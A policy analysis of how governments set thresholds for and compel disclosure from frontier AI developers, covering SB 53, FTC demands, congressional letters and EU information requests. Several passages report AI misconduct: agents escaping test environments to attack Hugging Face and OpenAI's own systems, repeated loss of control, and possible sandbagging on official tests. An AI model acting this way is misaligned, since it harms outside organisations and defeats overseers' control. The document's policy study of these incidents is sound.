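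A threshold based on test scores is hard to apply because nobody has the scores until the model exists, whereas a developer can predict its compute in advance. Scores also depend on the test conditions, and tests go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more serious problem that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under the law. The company might also train the model to do badly on the official test.

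Independent testers would reduce that temptation, but they cannot test every model. A regulator would still need a quick way to decide which models to send them, and training compute would probably work. Anthropic's framework similarly starts with compute and suggests adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

### The argument for regulating the company

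Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from the problems with compute that a company's own characteristics should trigger the law. Their premises are not equally strong.

They argue that regulation's main task at present is to help governments and the public understand risks that nobody can yet measure well, so coverage should not depend on first settling which properties make a model dangerous. This is persuasive, but it is mainly an argument against capability tests, since a developer can count computing operations without knowing anything about danger.

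They argue against a compute threshold because compute has become a poor guide to capability, is hard to define, and might be counted differently by each state. The example of o1-mini supports their argument. But they also accept that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any threshold legislators set in 2025. A compute threshold is therefore more likely to miss a smaller, efficient model than the largest ones.

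Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the worst risks do not come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold for a single model. These risks are good reasons for disclosure duties that cover the whole company, but weaker reasons for a spending threshold, because a law could impose those duties on any company that had trained one sufficiently large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise this as a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 partly works this way. It uses compute and revenue to define a large developer, whose framework must then cover governance and security.

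Another premise is that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators understand budgets better than training methods. American law often regulates banks and insurers by size, since their products change quickly, but approves medicines one at a time. The comparison is reasonable, though financial thresholds for AI have not been very stable. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave annual revenue of about $100 million as an example. Eleven months later, Anthropic proposed $500 million in its framework.

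Finally, they argue that a high enough spending threshold would exempt startups and let regulators concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Those firms could report at fixed intervals on any major new capability, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The state laws make that decision necessary because they require a report for a "substantially modified" model.

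The most damaging objection to a company-based law is that a small firm might build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. The California Legislature took the same risk with SB 53, and stated in the bill's findings that smaller companies may need further legislation.

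An additional threshold for a narrower class of models could help cover small, specialised developers. President Biden's 2023 order set one at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That would have covered a specialised laboratory far too small to meet a $1 billion test.

Corporate restructuring is a smaller worry. A developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden division would be obvious. Partial ownership is harder to address, because SB 53 does not say whether a technology group that owned 40% of a laboratory and supplied all its chips would control it. Casper and colleagues would treat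 companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer.

Open-weight releases are a problem for both general and firm-specific rules. A spending threshold would cover a large company that publishes a model's weights but not the thousands of companies that may download and modify them, and the original developer usually can't report what those companies do. One company controls the model only until its release, so a report before release matters more here than regular updates afterwards. SB 53 requires such a report for models above its compute threshold.

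*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, described thresholds based on the developer as generally undesirable but also advised against using compute alone. SB 53 uses both compute and revenue, so it follows neither the report nor the paper completely.

### Four invented developers

Consider four developers:

- A trained its best model with 3×10^26 operations and has annual revenue of $20 billion.
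- B used 2×10^26 operations. It has revenue of $300 million and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research.
- C used 8×10^25 operations and has revenue of $1 billion. Its model scores as well as A's on capability tests.
- D used 1.2×10^26 operations. It has little revenue of its own but belongs to a very large group.

Anthropic's example thresholds in 2025 were about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The company gave no figures for the compute and capability tests meant to accompany them, so the table applies only the financial part. The 2026 version requires more than 10^25 operations and either more than $500 million in AI-derived revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The capability test in the last column covers any model that performs at least as well as A's.

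| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Capability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered, with full duties | Covered | Covered, if over $500 million of its revenue comes from AI | Covered |
| B | Covered, with basic duties only | Covered | Covered, through research spending | Unknown until tested |
| C | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if over half its revenue comes from AI | Covered |
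| D | Covered, with full duties | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown until tested |

A revenue test can miss a company like B, which used twice the threshold amount of compute and spends five times its revenue on research. Under SB 53, B owes only a basic model report and incident reports, and it does not face the civil penalty. Someone is funding that research, though, and if one investor controls B and has enough revenue, B becomes a large developer too. B's duties may therefore depend on its shareholder agreements.

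A compute threshold fails most clearly with C, whose model is as capable as A's but which has no obligations under SB 53. C is 2×10^25 operations below that law's threshold, and more reinforcement learning or a decision to count a teacher model's compute could put it over. Anthropic's 2026 threshold is ten times lower, so C easily meets the compute condition, but whether it is covered would still depend on where its revenue comes from.

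SB 53 deals best with D, because it adds the group's revenue to D's. The scope section of Anthropic's 2026 framework does not mention affiliates. The framework might cover D through its research spending, but D's training run could have cost far less than $1 billion. Adding an affiliate clause might not be enough, since the group could be a mining company with almost no revenue from AI.

Only the capability test treats A and C alike because their models are alike. It cannot classify B or D until someone tests their models. Both used more compute than C, but C is evidence that compute alone does not determine how capable a model is.

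A rule could cover all four by combining the 10^25 threshold with SB 53's revenue test, affiliates included, and adding the spending test for B. But it would also cover a large retailer that had trained a fairly ordinary model for its own use. Curl's solution to the Airbnb problem, which limits the rule to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, would help. The rule would then have to define such a business, and D's owner might argue that it had none.

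### When a general line fits one company

Any of these tests would probably cover only a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this as an advantage of compute thresholds, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry is small. A rule that covers only a few companies is not firm-specific as long as the next company to cross the threshold would owe the same disclosures.

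In a small industry with wide gaps between companies, a drafter can set a threshold in whichever gap gives the desired result. Any threshold between $1 billion and $20 billion in a developer's own revenue separates A from the other three developers. A legislator who wanted to regulate only A could choose $5 billion and describe it as a test for very large companies, without mentioning A. C might lobby for a compute threshold of 10^26, which is a round number with plenty of precedent and would exempt C while covering A.

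The wording of such a law would not reveal the motive, but other evidence might. The drafters should be able to justify the threshold without referring to any company's position, for instance by the cost of compliance or by test results for models of that size. It matters whether other companies can enter the class later. A threshold based on the previous year's revenue allows this, while a rule for companies that had trained a certain model before a past date would fix the list permanently. Late changes to the threshold also deserve attention, especially if only one or two companies benefit.

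SB 53's revenue threshold changed during drafting. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators first added a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among changes made to address opponents' concerns. B would have been a large developer under the earlier version. The change shows that the figure was partly the result of bargaining, but not that anyone wanted to help a particular company.

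The same questions may apply to Anthropic's proposed threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has shared a draft federal bill, based on its framework, with members of Congress. Anthropic would presumably have to comply with the rule too, so the burden would not fall only on its competitors. Still, a company that helps choose a threshold knows which competitors it would cover and which it would exempt.

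Thresholds need updating, and each update is another chance to include or exclude a particular company. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and it accepted public comments until June 2026. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the Legislature can make the changes, although an earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust its scope by regulation.

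The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold itself. This should be quicker, but it gives officials more discretion over a very small group of companies. Anthropic's framework suggests yearly reviews by an agency, with safeguards against overbroad discretion and the same standards for all covered models of equivalent capability. The equal-standards principle would help C's competitors object if an agency kept exempting C, provided someone had tested C's model.

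### The cost to small firms

Investors in startups make a different complaint, that disclosure rules favour large companies even when nobody intends them to. *AI Model Facts*, written by Perault and published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that mandatory disclosures carry penalties for mistakes, so a company has to pay people to collect and check the information. A large company may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may not have one. If the startup moves engineers from its product to disclosure work, it becomes less able to compete, and the market becomes more concentrated.

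The argument is right about fixed costs. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a startup that earns $10 million but 0.01% for developer A. Different rules in different states would widen the gap, because much of the extra legal work is the same whatever the company's size.

The reply is that thresholds exempt the startup. LawAI estimated in 2024 that training a model with more than 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million, far more than most startups can afford. A company that can afford it but earns less than $500 million, like B, has only the basic duties under SB 53. The basic model report also resembles the alternative Perault proposes. His "AI Model Facts" sheet would include the release date and supported languages, both of which SB 53 requires, along with links to the terms of service. It would also include the company's headquarters location and perhaps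 scores on established benchmarks, which SB 53's basic report leaves out.

The small-firm argument mostly fails against the frontier laws. It is stronger against rules with no size limit, such as California's duty to publish documentation about training data. It would also apply if officials adopted the broad reading of SB 53 for companies that fine-tune other people's models. Perault would limit his fact sheet to developers of base models, because a startup that fine-tunes a base model usually does not know how the original developer trained it.

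If computing prices fall until 10^26 operations cost $5 million, many small companies could become frontier developers, though those with little revenue would still owe only the basic duties. A minimum training cost like SB 1047's would exempt these small companies entirely. But it would also exempt one that had cheaply trained a dangerous model, even though the basic incident report might be the only warning officials could expect from that company.

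## Do general rules produce comparable disclosure in practice?

California's experience suggests that general rules make disclosure only partly comparable. SB 53 has led large developers to publish documents on the same topics, but each developer can rate its risks on its own scale, and the law did not cover the best-known incidents of 2026. Evidence is still limited because SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and enforcement elsewhere started later or has not started.

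### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined SB 53 about a year after the law passed. It was written to guide officials rather than audit companies, and its summary gives no count of what developers filed. It focuses on choices California still has to make, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

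The title describes SB 53's approach, which is to trust AI companies, who have most of the relevant expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. In 2026, California relied much more on trust than on verification, because SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check its documents. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their criticisms carry some weight because the group is close to the law and the industry. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and another works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, advised the group and has since joined OpenAI.

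The public cannot yet see what was reported to the Office of Emergency Services, because the filings are confidential and the first anonymised totals are not due until January 2027. Even then, a total of four incidents could mean one at each of four companies or all four at one company.

### Escapes from testing at three companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53 therefore let the companies choose what to tell the public. The invented case of the freight company would probably have fallen outside those rules too.

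Their statements do allow one useful comparison, since they show that containment failed at all three companies. A mistake peculiar to OpenAI is therefore a less likely cause. But the statements do not show which company has the worst problem.

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic count different things, so OpenAI's higher number doesn't show that it lost control of its agents more often. OpenAI told California's Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. Anthropic said that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. An agent can escape without entering anyone else's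 systems, so Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many times it lost control in total.

The number of tests matters too. Suppose one company loses control of a model 80 times in a million test runs, and another does so three times in 10,000. The second company's rate is almost four times as high (0.03% versus 0.008%). Comparing the two would require a shared definition of losing control, the number of runs, and some account of how hard each company looked for failures, since a company with poor monitoring will find fewer of them.

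OpenAI's figure also came from an investigation of OpenAI. SB 53 did not require Anthropic or Meta to produce an equivalent one.

Changing the definition of a reportable incident would help, though the proposals differ. Engadget reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom went further in September by asking experts to advise on including loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The difference matters because the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator access. Such an attack would probably count as a loss of control, but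 it might not meet OpenAI's narrower description because the target was not an outside organisation.

### Two disputes over OpenAI's safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of failing to do so.

The first accusation came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous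 and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, so the public learned what the condition was only when OpenAI said the model did not meet it.

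OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Without an agreed measure, outsiders can't tell whether the condition applied, and a prosecutor would have the same difficulty.

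The second accusation, in September, concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the company's next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers.

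OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyber risk, because OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework. It is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, so readers would have no other rating to use.

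The missing tiers for manipulation may matter least in California, because SB 53, unlike the EU Code, does not cover that risk. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers but not published them. In that case it would have done the assessment it promised, and the dispute would be about whether its system cards summarised the results adequately.

After the February accusation, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In November, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53, but its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A breach of another statute can support an unfair competition claim, so SB 53 could still become part of the case. OpenAI said it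 had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. As far as public reports show, no court or regulator has ruled on either of the Midas Project's accusations.

### Comparing cyber risk ratings

In the system cards at issue in these disputes, OpenAI rated the cyber risk of GPT-5.3-Codex "high" in February and that of Astra "critical" in September. Both ratings use the Preparedness Framework, whose highest level, "critical," means that a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. A reader can therefore see that, by OpenAI's assessment, its models became considerably more dangerous in seven months.

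The same reader cannot work out Astra's tier under the Frontier Governance Framework, because OpenAI has written two scales for cyber offence and published results on only one. The thresholds in the two documents may differ, so the top level on one scale may not match the top tier on the other.

Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for SB 53 while keeping its existing safety policy. Comparing companies is harder still. If a competitor rates its model at level two of four, the model could be less dangerous than Astra, or it could be equally capable but come from a company that reserves its higher levels for more serious dangers. To tell which, a reader would need each company's definitions of its levels and the test results and conditions behind the rating.

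*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus among American states that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Even if every state adopted such a law, readers would still struggle to compare cyber ratings, because states can require companies to have a rating scale without agreeing on what it should be.

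### What researchers get by asking every company the same questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows comparison between companies. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, and how people use the model after release. Most of this disclosure is voluntary, so the index is a baseline for judging later laws, not evidence of what a law has achieved.

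For the latest edition, published in December 2025, the researchers asked companies to submit reports covering the indicators, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, they collected information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the average score as 41 out of 100, though the abstract of the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 40. The table shows the highest score and five of the lower ones, with the models and report authors listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

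| Company | Model | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | The company | 95 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | The researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | The company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | The researchers | 26 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | The researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | The researchers | 14 |

IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions if it wants to. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and in the index, such companies disclosed considerably more than those that also serve consumers, perhaps because their customers ask for more information. Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are some of the largest developers, were among six companies that scored zero on the group of indicators that includes basic facts such as a model's size and architecture.

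The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this exaggerates the change. The researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. They also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which scored 86 points between them. An average of 41 across 13 companies makes 533 points in total, so the other nine companies averaged just under 50. Without the four new companies, the fall is about half as large.

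Some of the decline was probably real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, and Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

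Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that companies that signed the EU Code tend to score slightly higher. The Code may not be the cause, because signing is voluntary and companies that already disclose more may find it easier to sign. SB 53 was not yet in force, so it cannot have had much influence on the scores. The index's next edition won't measure the law's effect very well either, because a company could comply fully and still score low by not disclosing things the index covers but the law does not require, such as training data and model size.

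The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its summer 2026 AI Safety Index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Its evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. SB 53 allows such changes but requires developers to publish them, so outsiders can compare a company's new framework with its old one even when they can't compare it with a competitor's.

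### Why the same duty produced different disclosures

Vague duties, permitted redaction and weak enforcement could each explain why companies bound by the same law disclose different things. Each problem needs a different remedy, so we should ask how much a reader would gain if California fixed each one.

Stronger enforcement would fill gaps in what each company publishes, but it would not make the results comparable. If the Attorney General sued over the missing risk tiers and won, OpenAI would have to publish Astra's tier for loss of control. Readers still could not compare that tier with Anthropic's result, because it would be on OpenAI's own scale.

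It is also too early to say how weak the enforcement is, because an office that does not discuss its investigations can look inactive when it is not. In September, the California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly. Still, seven months passed between the Midas Project's accusations with no public guidance on how to read a framework. A short statement from the state about when a "clarification" counts as a change would have helped every developer without requiring a lawsuit.

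There is little evidence that redaction caused the differences. The disputes over OpenAI's frameworks concerned ratings it did not publish and a condition it interpreted narrowly, not redacted passages. The Attorney General's complaint about redacted documents concerns OpenAI's responses to subpoenas, whereas SB 53's redaction rule covers documents that developers publish. Researchers could test the effect of redaction by collecting the explanations developers must give for their redactions and checking whether one company withholds the kind of test result that another publishes.

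Vague duties are the main reason disclosures are hard to compare. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence in the February dispute, but SB 53 allowed it to write the commitment it would later have to follow. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The September dispute arose only because OpenAI had promised something specific enough to check, so other developers may make their commitments vaguer when they next revise their frameworks.

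The best defence of this freedom is what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The first risk is real because AI is changing quickly. OpenAI's models went from the "high" cyber level to the top of its scale in seven months, so if legislators had fixed a scale in 2025, it might already have needed replacing.

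But this argument supports letting companies choose their precautions more than it supports letting them choose how to report results. California could let each developer decide what to do about a model that is good at hacking and still require a common format for the test results.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack because it defines an incident narrowly, a problem separate from the three causes. Even a precise, fully enforced law with no redactions would not have covered the attack if its definition were as narrow. This problem may be the easiest to fix, since OpenAI and the governor both want the law to cover more of what happens in testing.

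On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that address both scope and vagueness. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and that developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents. California has not yet enacted these proposals. Independent testing could make results much easier to compare if the testers used the same methods at every company. A baseline standard would help less with comparison, because readers who know that two developers both passed still don't know whose model is more dangerous.

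## How can a government demand disclosure from one company, and what limits does the law set?

An investigation of one company, like the one that produced OpenAI's count of lost-control incidents, can obtain logs, emails and sworn testimony that no general disclosure law yet requires. US law does little to stop officials from asking for this material, but it protects a company much more when they want to punish it or restrict its business. Some of the leading free-speech cases put general disclosure laws at greater legal risk than single-firm demands.

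### Orders and demands from the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has two main ways to make a company hand over information.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order a company to answer written questions about its business, even if no one suspects a violation. The FTC uses these orders for studies. In January 2024 it sent them to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn about cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The companies had 45 days to supply their agreements, explain the strategy behind them and describe how each partnership affected product releases. They also had to supply whatever they had told other governments on these topics. The FTC may publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Its staff published a report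 on the partnerships a year after sending the orders.

US law makes it easier to question a few companies than many. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally must seek approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more companies the same questions. The FTC can avoid this step by asking only nine, which could be nearly all the frontier developers.

In an investigation, the FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony by issuing a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. It needs reason to believe that the recipient has information relevant to a possible violation, such as an unfair or deceptive practice, but the recipient need not be suspected of it. The FTC must describe the conduct it is investigating and the law that may apply.

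The FTC used these demands in its 2026 investigation of AI companies. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after it had reportedly been under way for months (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the two companies received the demands two weeks later. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), and on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Testimony under a civil investigative demand goes to the FTC's own investigators, although CBS News suggests that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress.

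Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because the FTC cannot penalise a company merely for having a dangerous model. If a company advertised safeguards that its own incident records contradict, that could be deception. It would be harder to show that an agent's attack on Hugging Face during an internal test was unfair to consumers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, hinted at his approach when he said, according to Infobae, that the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, which would make it easier to hold the companies responsible.

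A company that objects can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, usually within 20 days. The FTC decides the petition itself and puts it on the public record, so a company that objects may reveal an investigation that nobody knew about. The company can also refuse to comply and wait for the FTC to go to court. It faces no penalty for ignoring a civil investigative demand until a judge orders it to comply. (Ignoring a section 6(b) order can lead to a daily fine after a formal notice of default.)

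A company that challenges an agency's disclosure demand in court will probably lose. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. Even "official curiosity" about whether a company is obeying the law can be enough. Corporations also have no Fifth Amendment right to withhold documents that incriminate them, although they can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers.

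A company has a better defence if it can show that the demand was retaliatory. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the agency was probably punishing it for its reporting. An AI company that had publicly criticised the government could make the same argument, but it would need evidence of motive. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. That warning isn't proof of retaliation, and the FTC sent OpenAI a similar demand.

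Information a company hands over in an FTC investigation is exempt from public records requests. The FTC can still use it in a lawsuit, share it with other law enforcers who promise confidentiality, and give it to a congressional committee that asks.

### Reporting duties in a settlement

An FTC investigation often ends in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts continuing duties without necessarily admitting that it broke the law. The order can require disclosures that no statute requires. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement, which does not bind its competitors, obliges the company to report to the FTC within 30 days when someone compromises the data of 500 or more users, and to pay for regular outside assessments for 20 years.

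An FTC consent order is public, but the reports that follow usually are not, and the FTC can remove business secrets from any it releases. A company that breaks its order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The order is therefore stricter than the law it enforces, because a first unfair or deceptive practice often carries no fine.

A company can refuse to sign a consent order, and the FTC then has to prove its case. An order's terms must also be clear. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required "reasonable" data security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to keep AI agents "under adequate control" might fail for the same reason, but an order to report within three days whenever an agent reaches an outside network probably would not.

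By early November 2026, the FTC had announced no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic, so the investigation had not yet produced an order of this kind.

### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

A letter from a member of Congress is only a request, even when it opens an investigation. On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack. He asked 16 questions and requested records of how the company handles rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He wanted answers by 1 October. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that one question covered every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

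Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, had already spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Hawley complained that they could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted details about it. He also claimed that the company knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. But METR had not determined when OpenAI found out, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The company's internal messages would probably show when it did, and neither METR's review nor any state incident report would have to include them.

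OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its own investigation and published report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. House members had earlier asked the company for incident logs by 24 August and received only some, a week late. Because ignoring a letter carries no penalty, a company has good reason to answer politely and incompletely.

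A congressional committee needs a subpoena to compel an answer. Congress's power to issue one comes from its power to make laws, so the subject must be something it could legislate on. AI incidents easily qualify. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court said that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure, but judges rarely ask whether a committee's stated purpose is its real one.

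A company usually cannot sue to block a congressional subpoena, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. To challenge the subpoena, the company has to refuse to comply and then defend itself. Contempt of Congress is punishable by up to a year in prison, but only the Justice Department can prosecute it. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance, though a frontier developer could release several new models before the court rules. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, in October 2015 and did not get a court order until August 2016, ten months later.

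Congress offers the least protection for secrets. Its committees do not have to follow the confidentiality rules that bind the FTC, and they may publish what they receive. They also claim that they need not respect attorney-client privilege. In practice, companies negotiate terms, such as letting committee staff read sensitive documents without keeping copies.

An inquiry also depends on who chairs the panel. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Hawley stands to lose his chair in January, and his successor may drop the inquiry or widen it.

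Members of Congress can put the same questions to many companies. In 2023 Senator Mark Warner sent 16 questions about AI security to ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as ExecutiveGov's *Sen. Mark Warner Asks Tech Companies to Provide Information AI Security Strategies* (2023) reports. The answers could have shown which problems were common to the industry, but Warner had no more power than Hawley to make the companies reply.

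### The European Commission's first requests

The European Commission can impose a fine without first asking a judge to enforce its demand. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models that ignores an information request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as for breaking the Act itself. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

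The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia in August 2026, within weeks of gaining these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is unlikely to be right for all of them because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August.

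Some of the requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The others went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, and asked for the summaries and for details of how the companies complied with copyright law. A company that had done either would presumably have avoided these requests, so the AI Office chose the recipients for what they had failed to do. That is close to how a general rule works, even though each request binds one company.

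It's less clear how the AI Office chose whom to ask about safety. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures about their summer incidents insufficient. Meta disclosed a similar incident, but the public does not know whether the AI Office sent Meta the same questions.

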